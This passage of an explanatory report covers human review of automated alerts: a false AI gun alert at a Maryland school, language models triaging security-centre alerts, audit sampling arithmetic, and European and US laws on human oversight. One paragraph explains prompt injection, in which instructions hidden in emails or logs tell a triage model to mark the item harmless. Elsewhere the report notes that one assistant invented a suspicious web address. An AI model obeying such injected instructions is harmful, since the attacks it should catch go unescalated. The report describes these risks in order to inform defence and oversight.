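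The principal did make one, and unlike a pilot with a failing autopilot, had time to make another phone call before contacting the resource officer. But the school system had sent the principal an alarming picture in a format that could hide the cancellation, and the inspector general could not verify the principal's training. Many people would probably have done the same in that position. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". Jones later praised the schools and the police for their response, and agreed with them on annual retraining.

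On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) lists the claims as negligence, false arrest, false imprisonment and unreasonable search and seizure. The complaint alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four students, and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error before the alert reached the schools. It also alleges that the school system used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). No court has yet ruled on these claims. The allegation about protocols is hard to reconcile with the school system's published procedure, though a procedure that staff have barely practised may offer little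 protection.

Omnilert apologised to the students after they sued. It also argued that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, that the school's staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that "everyone who received it was notified". If the last point is correct, Omnilert sent the principal a cancellation, but the principal may not have read it.

At OpenAI, by contrast, blame fell on the leaders. Some employees had reportedly urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders decided against it, and the chief executive apologised. The leaders may have been blamed because the press learned about the internal debate. Without those reports, the public might have assumed that a reviewer had overlooked the account.

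### Making a cancellation count

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends the alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told the Banner that "principals are not security experts". The team reviews each alert and may then send the principal a picture to ask who the student is. The principal can still contribute local knowledge but has no unverified alarm to pass on. RATP did something similar in the Paris metro, where staff in one room checked the alerts before the command post heard about them. Stoddard said the county had had no false positives. However, he also described contacting the parents of students with toy weapons, so he may have meant that no false alert had led to a police response. Charles County also has far fewer students than Baltimore County.

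Sending an alert to fewer people helps even if everyone is conscientious. Suppose each person who gets an alert has a 95 per cent chance of noticing the cancellation in time. With three recipients, the chance that all of them notice is 0.95³, or 86 per cent. With 15, it falls to 46 per cent, so at least one person would probably still believe there was a gun. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and the school system agreed to adopt the report's recommendations.

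If only a few people review alerts, nobody may answer one that arrives at seven in the evening, even though a real gun needs an immediate response. One solution is a time limit, after which the software automatically sends the police any alert that nobody has judged, marked as unverified. The police would then receive some false alerts, but they would know that nobody at the school system had confirmed them.

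If many people must receive the alert, the sender can require each of them to confirm the cancellation. Pilots similarly repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers, who can then hear whether the pilot received them correctly. With this rule, safety staff in Baltimore County could have seen within a minute or two that the principal had not confirmed, and phoned. But asking 15 people to confirm thousands of cancellations would create a new kind of alert fatigue, and people would soon confirm without reading, so confirmation works best with a short list of recipients.

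A simpler improvement is to show the cancellation on the alert itself. The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. If the app replaced the image with a notice that safety staff had cancelled the alert, a principal enlarging the picture would almost certainly see it, although this would not help anyone looking at a screenshot.

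The dispatcher has the last chance to stop the response. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. Officers would also learn that a call had started with an AI alert, and the designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone overrode a cancellation. The group has an obvious interest in showing that the county's procedures were inadequate, but a check by the dispatcher addresses the failure at Kenwood better than retraining does. The check would have worked even though the principal missed the text message, provided that the resource officer told the precinct where the report came from.

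Safety staff can also cancel an alert about a real gun, because they judge each alert in a minute or two from an image and a short video. A principal who sees a weapon must therefore be free to call the police without anyone's permission. The dispatcher can ask callers whether they have seen the gun themselves or are passing on an alert.

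## Can language models do the first review?

Three people reviewed the gun alert at Kenwood High School, but most alerts get less attention. Security centres can't have a person spend even a few minutes on every alert, so researchers and companies have begun to use large language models, the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the first review.

A classifier takes a fixed set of facts about a case and returns a score. A language model set up for triage does more of an analyst's job. It reads the alert, searches other records for an explanation, and may search again depending on the results. It then writes a verdict with reasons and either closes the case or escalates it to a person. This could help most with alerts triggered by harmless activity.

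If the model escalates a harmless alert, a person loses a few minutes checking it. But if it closes an alert about a real attack, probably nobody will look at it again, and the organisation may never learn of the mistake. The number of alerts a system closes is therefore a poor measure of its value unless someone also finds out how many of them were about real attacks.

### An investigator, a challenger and a judge

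*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising such a review, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network under attack and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. The model received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding records.

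All five methods missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. The simplest, in which the model made a few searches and answered, did best. The records of each investigation suggest three reasons for the misses:

- The model often closed an alert because its searches had found nothing. With one method, it closed 99 per cent of attack alerts when every search came back empty, but 30 per cent when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing.
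- Asking the model to review its own verdict made matters worse. In one method, it changed 95 verdicts, 79 of which had been right.
- The model searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one, although only escalated alerts would get a second look.

The researchers then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these problems. It gives the same language model three separate roles:

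1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and adds the results to a permanent log, which distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the verdict and for important gaps.
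4. The Judge decides. Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of an attack. Closing one requires evidence of a harmless explanation, or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. The Judge can also order another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

In one case, an employee's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because a person would be unlikely to log in so often. The Adversary objected that every login had succeeded and had come from the same address inside the company, which is what happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

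AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attack alerts and 12 harmless ones, so people would have had to read 230 alerts instead of 1,247. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3 per cent were harmless. Each review took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

### Where the improvement came from

The debate between the roles did not catch the extra attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a false alarm. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The full system reduced false alarms from five to one but processed more than five times as much text. Removing the Judge and letting the Adversary decide raised false alarms to nine. Removing only the Adversary made no statistically significant difference.

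Most of the gain in catching attacks must therefore have come from better investigation. Under AIDA's instructions, the Strategist must record a search that finds nothing as an open question unless the result establishes a harmless explanation. The system made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The main test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA, though nobody could have known this in advance. AIDA missed four of the five other attack alerts, including one of two about an attacker gaining extra privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but they are a better test of investigation than the 220. The result was more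 encouraging on a second recording with more varied attacks, where AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 337 alerts.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. In the smaller test, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, did as well as GPT-4.1. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, of similar size, caught only five of the 54 attack alerts. GPT-4.1 was already well behind the strongest models when the study appeared, so the results probably understate what such a system can do now.

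### Learning what one company escalates

Alerts from a working company are a harder test, because the right decision depends partly on what that company considers important. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and alerts from a large company's security centre. Their software uses 100 past alerts of one type, and the analysts' decisions on them, to write itself instructions. It revises these repeatedly, accepts only versions that escalate every past threat, and picks the one that makes the fewest other mistakes. If no version is acceptable, people continue to review all the alerts.

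The researchers then tried the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The table shows averages over three runs, and its figures for harmless alerts are calculated from the published accuracy.

| Type of alert | Threats escalated | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 of 66 | 34% |
| Suspicious program on a computer | about 48 of 60 | 76% |
| Theft of password data | 19 of 19 | 47% |
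| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 of 5 | 98% |

The model closed about 12 of 60 later threats of one type, even though it had missed no earlier threats with the same instructions. Some perfect scores are also weaker evidence than others, since a system that missed a fifth of all threats would still catch five out of five about one time in three. For phishing and password theft, the model avoided missing any threats by leaving most of the harmless alerts to people.

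The correct answers in this study were the analysts' own decisions, so the figures don't reveal any mistakes that the model copied from them.

### In working security centres

Early users mostly wanted help understanding alerts. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 per cent were about computer commands, typically what a particular command does, and 22 per cent were requests to write or improve text. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent of the questions.

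Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations. That may be true, but the analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to the company's systems and they were not allowed to give it confidential data.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that could look things up. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security centre for 14 months and built an assistant called the Companion. It searched the centre's records and drafted a report, and an analyst then decided what to do. It could read records but not change anything. It ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough for a single machine in the centre, so no sensitive data left the university.

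At first, analysts closed only three cases with the Companion in more than four weeks. They told the researchers that they always attached screenshots of their sources to a report, and one insisted on repeating the Companion's searches by hand. The researchers then had the program take a screenshot of every page it consulted. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the Companion for almost half of the centre's cases. The screenshots mostly repeated what the text already contained, but the language model could not have made them up because it produced only text.

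The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the analysts' final reports in 108 cases. Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text in 98 cases and its verdict in 72. Most of the disagreement arose because the Companion's verdicts were more cautious. Its verdict was uncertain in 40 cases, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert about a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often set up such tools, but the records the Companion could search didn't include that fact.

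The Companion also made plain mistakes. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information, and the Companion reported the malware as though it had been found on the computer. In another case, it invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered only by asking where the address had come from.

The published counts imply that the Companion labelled 38 cases harmless and the analysts agreed every time. The Companion may have been right in all 38, or the analysts may have stopped checking once they had a neat draft saying a case was harmless. The study doesn't show which, because nobody independently reinvestigated the cases and the analysts chose which ones to give the Companion. Towards the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The three main users seem to have saved 30 to 50 per cent of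 their time, though this is based on their own estimates of how long the work took before.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models, ahead of invented facts. Most wanted the models to lean towards false positives, even though these are the usual cause of alert fatigue.

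One manager described how careful checking might fade. People skip a review once because the model has been right so far, nothing bad happens, and they skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it. Another participant pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so an explanation may increase trust when it should not. Despite these worries, many participants expected to adopt the models because of competition.

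Several also brought up attacks on the model itself. An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, file names and log entries that a language model reads, a technique called prompt injection. An email might include an instruction to classify it as harmless, which a human analyst would find highly suspicious. The Companion's read-only access limits the damage from an injected instruction but would not prevent a false verdict of "harmless".

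### What makes a report convincing

People who check a model's work will mostly do so by reading its reports. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, asked 15 practitioners how they judge reports on security alerts and derived 11 criteria, which apply to reports by people and by software. The practitioners wanted reports to state clearly whether the alert is real and how urgent it is, then give specific next steps in order of priority. They also wanted each conclusion tied to evidence, so that someone else could follow the reasoning and see how the writer had considered whether the alert was a false alarm. Several complained about reports that list internet addresses without explaining what the machines are for.

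A language model can easily meet many of these criteria and still be wrong. The Strategist's verdict on the seven logins was clear and cited real records, but it did not seriously address the possibility that an ordinary mail program was responsible. To notice this, a reader would have had to think of the mail program independently, which takes knowledge of the network as well as careful reading.

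Judging reports is also less objective than a list of criteria makes it seem. When Okada and colleagues had two experienced people apply their checklist to ten real reports, the two agreed on whether the report satisfied an item for only just over 60 per cent of the items.

### Money laundering and moderation

A similar gap between good citations and good decisions has appeared in banking. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that gives a language model the bank's guidance, facts about the customer and a map of the related transactions. The model must cite evidence for its recommendation and separately list the evidence against it. The system then changes small details of the case to check that the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly.

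In tests, 98 per cent of the citations were valid. But the system's decisions about which alerts to escalate scored only 0.62 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 38 per cent of the alerts that deserved escalation. Its decisions may be useful as advice to an analyst, but they would be a poor basis for closing alerts automatically.

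Language models can also trace laundered funds after an alert. *AMLBench* (2026) tests agents that trace cryptocurrency from one account to the next. The agent chooses each search based on the last result and decides when to stop, which it does by requesting no more searches and submitting a valid answer. The simpler agents in Tsegai and colleagues' study often misjudged when they had searched enough.

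A wrongly closed alert is especially hard to discover in a bank, because there is usually no victim to complain. Platforms can discover some of their errors, but only when people complain. When Meta uses a language model to recheck a post before removing it, the model may wrongly judge the post harmless. The post then stays online, where users can still report it. If the model wrongly confirms the removal, the author can appeal.

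A language model can also read a platform's written policy, so moderators could change a rule without first collecting thousands of new examples. But people would still have to decide whose standard the policy should follow.

### How many closed cases should someone check?

The direct way to find wrongly closed cases is to have people re-examine a random sample. Suppose that 1 per cent of the cases a model closes are real. The chance that a sample of *n* closed cases contains no real one is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

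*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

An organisation therefore has to check 299 cases. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives nearly the same answer. The total number of closed cases hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 299 is enough whether the model has closed 10,000 cases or a million.

| Share of closed cases that are real | Cases to check | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
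| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

These figures assume that the checkers never make a mistake. If they overlook 30 per cent of the real cases, as volunteers did when searching for rare objects in pictures, they need to check 427 cases instead of 299.

A target miss rate of 1 per cent can also be far too lenient. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, only about 0.01 per cent of alerts were connected with a successful attack. Software that closed every alert there would miss every successful attack, but its miss rate among closed cases would be only about 0.01 per cent. An audit of 299 closed cases would find no missed attacks about 97 per cent of the time.

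When real cases are that rare, staged ones are more informative. A security team can carry out harmless imitations of attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the model closes. By the same arithmetic, 59 staged attacks give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a model that misses 5 per cent of such attacks. However, staged attacks test only the methods the team thought of, so they can't fully replace the random sample.

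Checkers can also spend extra time where mistakes are more likely. In the tests of the five simpler methods, when the model closed an alert after finding no records, the alert belonged to the attack about 18 per cent of the time, roughly twice the rate for its other closed alerts. A team could check a larger share of these alerts, as long as it also checked a random sample of the rest to catch unexpected failures.

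Chen and colleagues propose continuing to check samples after their system goes into use, and rewriting the instructions after even one missed threat. Their results suggest checking each type of alert separately, because good results for the other three types could have hidden the poor result for suspicious programs in a combined sample. A new model or new instructions would also require a new sample, since the old one shows only how the previous version behaved.

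The checkers should reach their own verdict before seeing the model's, because a report explaining why an alert is harmless could sway them, as the labels did in the face-matching experiment. A security centre could put the sampled cases back into the ordinary queue without the model's report, so analysts don't know which alerts the model has already closed.

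## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

An organisation can usually choose how many of its software's decisions people should check. For some decisions, though, the law requires a person to take part, however accurate the software is. The rules differ on when that person gets involved and how much they have to do.

| Rule | When a person comes in | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
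| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Before a decision with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Have real influence on the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Before the decision, or afterwards if the person affected asks | Be meaningfully involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Be able to understand, override and stop it; two people must confirm some identifications |
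| EU passenger data directive (2016/681) | After each automated match, before it goes to the police | Review the match individually |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | After a user complains about a platform's decision | Supervise the decision on the complaint |
| US Fourth Amendment, as applied in *United States v. Wilson* | Before police open a flagged file without a warrant | Have seen the file at the company that reported it |

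### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as uses a law may authorise. A European country could therefore let software make fraud findings by itself, as Michigan did, if the law gave people at least the right to reach a human, give their side and challenge the result.

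EU regulators said in guidelines from 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the ban on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee approve every result. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) quotes the guidelines as requiring oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not meet this requirement.

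Dividing the work between two companies looked like another way to avoid the legal requirements. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions.

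In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

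Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might count as a decision at one bank but only as advice at another, where staff often overrule it. How often people overrule the software therefore matters legally, but it is an imperfect test. An operator who accepts nearly every alert may be approving them without checking them, or may have very good software, such as London's current face-recognition system.

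It is also uncertain how far the judgment applies beyond credit. An alert that only puts a customer in an analyst's queue may not affect the customer seriously enough for the ban to apply, but one that almost always leads the bank to close the account probably would. The Dutch childcare-benefit scores fall between these cases. They only selected files for review, but an official who searches a whole file for mistakes is likely to find one. A separate EU directive covers police use of personal data and contains a similar ban, which the SCHUFA judgment did not interpret.

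### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes the regulators' idea into law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal data. Heavy reliance on a score therefore counts against the organisation, as in the SCHUFA case.

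The British act restricts automated decisions less than EU law does. It generally allows those with serious effects, but sets tighter limits if they use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. A reviewer may therefore get involved only after the decision, and only if somebody asks. A review on request would have been little help to the people in Michigan whose fraud notices went to online accounts they no longer used.

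Ministers can also make regulations on whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. These could make the test clearer, or they could let an organisation meet it formally without a person being meaningfully involved in practice.

### Overseeing high-risk systems

The GDPR and the British act regulate decisions, while the AI Act also regulates how companies build the software. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text with this year's amendments, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

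Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection against it, since labels swayed volunteers in the face-matching experiment even though the volunteers were examining the faces themselves. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors.

The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes picking faces out of a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because two reviewers who rely on each other can miss more errors than one careful reviewer. But the act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator. Two operators in the same police van could presumably satisfy the rule, as long as each reached their own verdict.

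EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception is not limited to urgent cases, such as when a wanted person may walk away during the second check. It covers the settings in which a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses people for welfare benefits or credit, but it leaves out software for detecting financial fraud. A bank's card-fraud filter therefore doesn't have to meet Article 14.

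These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep an older system outside the rules indefinitely by not changing its design significantly.

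Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management. Suppliers that follow a published standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the act, but most still lack that guidance.

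### Checking airline passengers one by one

The passenger data directive has the longest official record of human review. Airlines send booking details to a national passenger information unit one or two days before departure. Software compares the details with police databases and with fixed criteria, such as a booking through an agency that traffickers are known to use or an oddly long and expensive route. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that staff must review every match individually and by non-automated means. A common reason to reject a match is that the passenger merely shares a name with someone on a list.

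According to the European Commission (2020), the software flagged 0.25 per cent of passengers in 2018, and 0.04 per cent remained after individual review, or 16 per cent of those flagged. In 2019, it flagged 0.59 per cent, and the units passed 0.11 per cent on to the authorities after review, or 19 per cent of those flagged.

These reviewers do more than approve the software's matches. But a match that passes review is only a lead, so the figures don't show how many of the 1,100 were involved in any crime. They also don't show how many real suspects were among the 4,800 whom staff dropped.

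A Belgian human rights group challenged the directive, and the CJEU ruled in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The judges noted that at least five in six of the people the system identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches. (The Commission's percentages imply a slightly lower share for 2019, about 81 per cent.) The judges still accepted the system as suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but said that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

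Critics thought the judges were too generous. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that the error rate should have been enough to show that the system was unsuitable. The EU's data protection board, the EDPB, had earlier objected that the Commission offered few success stories compared with the mass of passenger data that the national units process.

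Almost any search for very rare cases produces a high share of false matches, so a high share does not by itself make a system unsuitable. How seriously a false match affects the traveller and whether the reviewers catch it matter more. On the second point, the critics have a stronger case than the error rate alone suggests, because the judges made the system's suitability depend on human review, and nobody had measured how well that review worked.

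Under the judges' ruling, governments must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary. The person affected must eventually be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. The judges also ruled out self-learning systems, as EU Reporter noted. They did so partly because nobody might be able to explain why such a system had produced a match, so the reviewer and the passenger would have no explanation to test.

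### Complaints about platforms

The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically, but users then have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

Supervision could require much less than the individual review that airline passengers get. The wording leaves open whether a person must read each complaint or whether one employee may approve hundreds of decisions drafted by a language model. The closer the employee's role is to a token gesture, the harder it would be to defend as supervision, but the article sets no minimum time or maximum caseload.

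The rule also helps only people who complain, which few YouTube users did when the platform relied more heavily on software in 2020.

### When nobody at Google had looked

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had found that four images attached to a user's emails matched images that employees had previously classified as child sexual abuse. Google reported the files to a national clearing house, which forwarded the report to the police. Nobody at either organisation had opened the files. A police officer opened them without a warrant and used what they showed to obtain warrants for the user's email account and home. The court was not asking whether a human review would have been more accurate.

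The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police may generally repeat that search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. The government argued that Google's automated match was equivalent to an employee viewing the files. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because the officer had learned what the images showed, while Google's report had given only a general category. Also, employees had viewed another person's copies of the images, not this user's files. The court overturned the conviction.

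Other American courts have ruled differently. Two federal appeals courts had already allowed similar searches, partly because a match of this kind is very reliable. A California court upheld the same man's separate state conviction, which was based on the same search.

A match with a known file is one of the most dependable alerts, so having a Google employee look at the files would have added little accuracy, but it would have changed whether the police could lawfully open them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore gives companies a reason to make employees look at more images of abuse, which is distressing work. The police can make this review unnecessary by asking a judge for a warrant before they open the files.

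### Does a required reviewer protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and made two main objections. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but research had mostly failed to find this ability. They also help legitimise poor systems, because an agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, the reviewer is an obvious person to blame.

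The first objection is strongest against rules that give reviewers a duty, such as remaining aware of automation bias, without the means to carry it out. It is weaker where reviewers have their own information, as the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania did. The second objection would apply even if every reviewer were excellent. In the passenger data judgment, for example, the judges relied on the human check when they accepted software that was usually wrong.

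Brennan-Marquez and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether a person only appears to be involved. They distinguish four situations:

| | A person really has influence | No person has influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| No person appears to be involved | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature kept because it is familiar, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, a person is kept in a process for appearance. *Strange Loops* gives the example of a clerk at a vehicle-licensing office who rejects a form on a technicality and has no power to make an exception. Michigan's fraud examiners were in much the same position when they followed the software's rules. Someone who deals with such a clerk may waste effort on persuasion instead of challenging the rule.

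Faux automation also leads people to blame the wrong party. Users who believe software removed their post will blame the software, even if a badly trained moderator was responsible. In both cases, the public finds it harder to decide whether it wants a task automated, because it can't see how much of the task is already automated.

The scheme is deliberately simple and covers only whether the person is visible. The French offence report that named the railway operator but not the algorithm would count as manifest humanity, because a person did make the observation. But a defendant might want to know that an algorithm was involved, so a fuller test would also cover whether the software's part in the decision is visible.

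Defenders of human review can reply that these criticisms describe bad review, which better rules could improve. Ben Wagner, whom Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite, warned that a powerless reviewer is a "human fig-leaf" and proposed seven criteria for identifying a real one, including enough time, access to information and the authority to change the decision. Specialists interviewed for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise said that oversight depends on the reviewer's training, authority and knowledge of when to question the software.

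The laws deal with the reviewer's authority fairly well, and several also address information, but none of the European or British rules in the first table sets a minimum time for a review. The largest omission is a measure of how well reviewers perform, though the wrong measure could make matters worse. Suppose a government judged its passenger reviewers by the share of matches they reject, which was 81 per cent in 2019. If the software flagged another 5,900 obviously harmless people per million, that share would rise to 91 per cent even if the reviewers' judgment had not improved. A better test would mix in cases with known answers and count how often reviewers wrongly accept or reject a match.

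Green would go further and require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. This would be slow, and some failures appear only in real use. But a limited trial can produce much of the evidence, as Amsterdam's comparison of its welfare model with its own caseworkers showed. None of the rules in the first table requires such a comparison.

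## Which judgments can be delegated, and which should stay with people?

Dealing with an alert involves at least seven judgments, and an organisation can give some of them to software and leave the rest to people. Most legal rules about human review instead treat a decision as a single act by either a person or a machine. The four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues set out end when somebody acts, so they leave out revising the rule afterwards and answering to the person affected. They also treat weighing harms as part of choosing an action.

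### Seven judgments in three cases

The following three cases are invented but typical. A suitcase stands alone on a station platform for a minute. Someone greets a friend online with a slur that their own community uses affectionately, and a stranger reports the comment. A bank blocks a customer's first payment to a new landlord.

| Judgment | The suitcase | The comment | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|
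| Noticing a case | Nobody has stood beside it for a minute | A stranger reports it | The sum is large and the recipient is new |
| Matching it to a category | Is it luggage, and is it unattended? | Does it fit the definition of hate speech? | Does it resemble known frauds? |
| Reading its context | Is the owner buying coffee? | Are the two people friends? | Is the customer moving house? |
| Weighing the harms of each error | A needless evacuation or a missed bomb | A silenced greeting or abuse left online | A lost flat or a stolen deposit |
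| Choosing the action | Watch, send a patrol or evacuate | Leave, hide or remove | Release, hold or refuse |
| Changing the rule | Should one minute become five? | Should the policy exempt reclaimed slurs? | Should first rent payments have their own rule? |
| Answering to the person affected | Explain why guards opened the suitcase | Explain the removal and hear an appeal | Explain the block and listen to the customer |

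These judgments don't always happen in this order. Managers usually weigh the harms when they set the threshold, before any alert exists, and the operator may never learn how they did it. Software can also make several judgments at once. A classifier trained on past removals reproduces both how moderators matched comments to the policy and how seriously they took each kind of mistake.

### Five questions for each judgment

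Five questions help people decide whether software should make a judgment. Is there a right answer that someone can check? Does feedback on the judgment arrive? Can someone undo the action? Does the decision set a rule for later cases? Is someone owed a reason for the decision?

An organisation needs checkable answers and feedback to find out whether its software is good enough. A station can check whether a suitcase has an owner nearby, but if it never reviews unflagged footage, it won't learn how many bags its software missed. If staff can undo an action, a mistake does less harm before they discover it. If a decision sets a rule, the same mistake can recur thousands of times. Even a correct decision can wrong someone who never learns the reason for it.

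| Judgment | Checkable answer? | Feedback? | Can someone undo it? | Sets a rule? | Reason owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Yes | On misses, only if staff sample | Often, if a later check finds the case | No | Rarely |
| Matching | Usually for bags and payments, less often for posts | Sometimes | Yes, until someone acts | Sometimes | If action follows |
| Reading context | Partly | If someone asks the person | Yes, until someone acts | Rarely | If action follows |
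| Weighing harms | No | On the size of the harms, not their importance | For future cases only | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the action | Partly | Sometimes | Depends on the action | Sometimes | Yes |
| Changing the rule | No | Slowly | For future cases only | Yes | Yes, to everyone it covers |
| Answering | The facts, but not whether they justify the action | If the person can reply | Yes, by correcting the explanation | Sometimes | Yes |

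Noticing possible problems is the easiest judgment to delegate, provided someone checks a sample of what the software did not flag. The case for keeping people is strongest for weighing harms and changing the rule, because no test could show that software had chosen correctly. Choosing an action falls in between. A bank can reasonably let software hold a payment for an hour, but closing the account is much harder to undo. Software can also write the explanation, but the customer needs to be able to reach someone who can change the result.

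The answers can conflict. Nobody can fully undo a station evacuation, which is a reason to involve a person, but if the danger is real, waiting for that person could be worse.

### Officials who rethink the rule first

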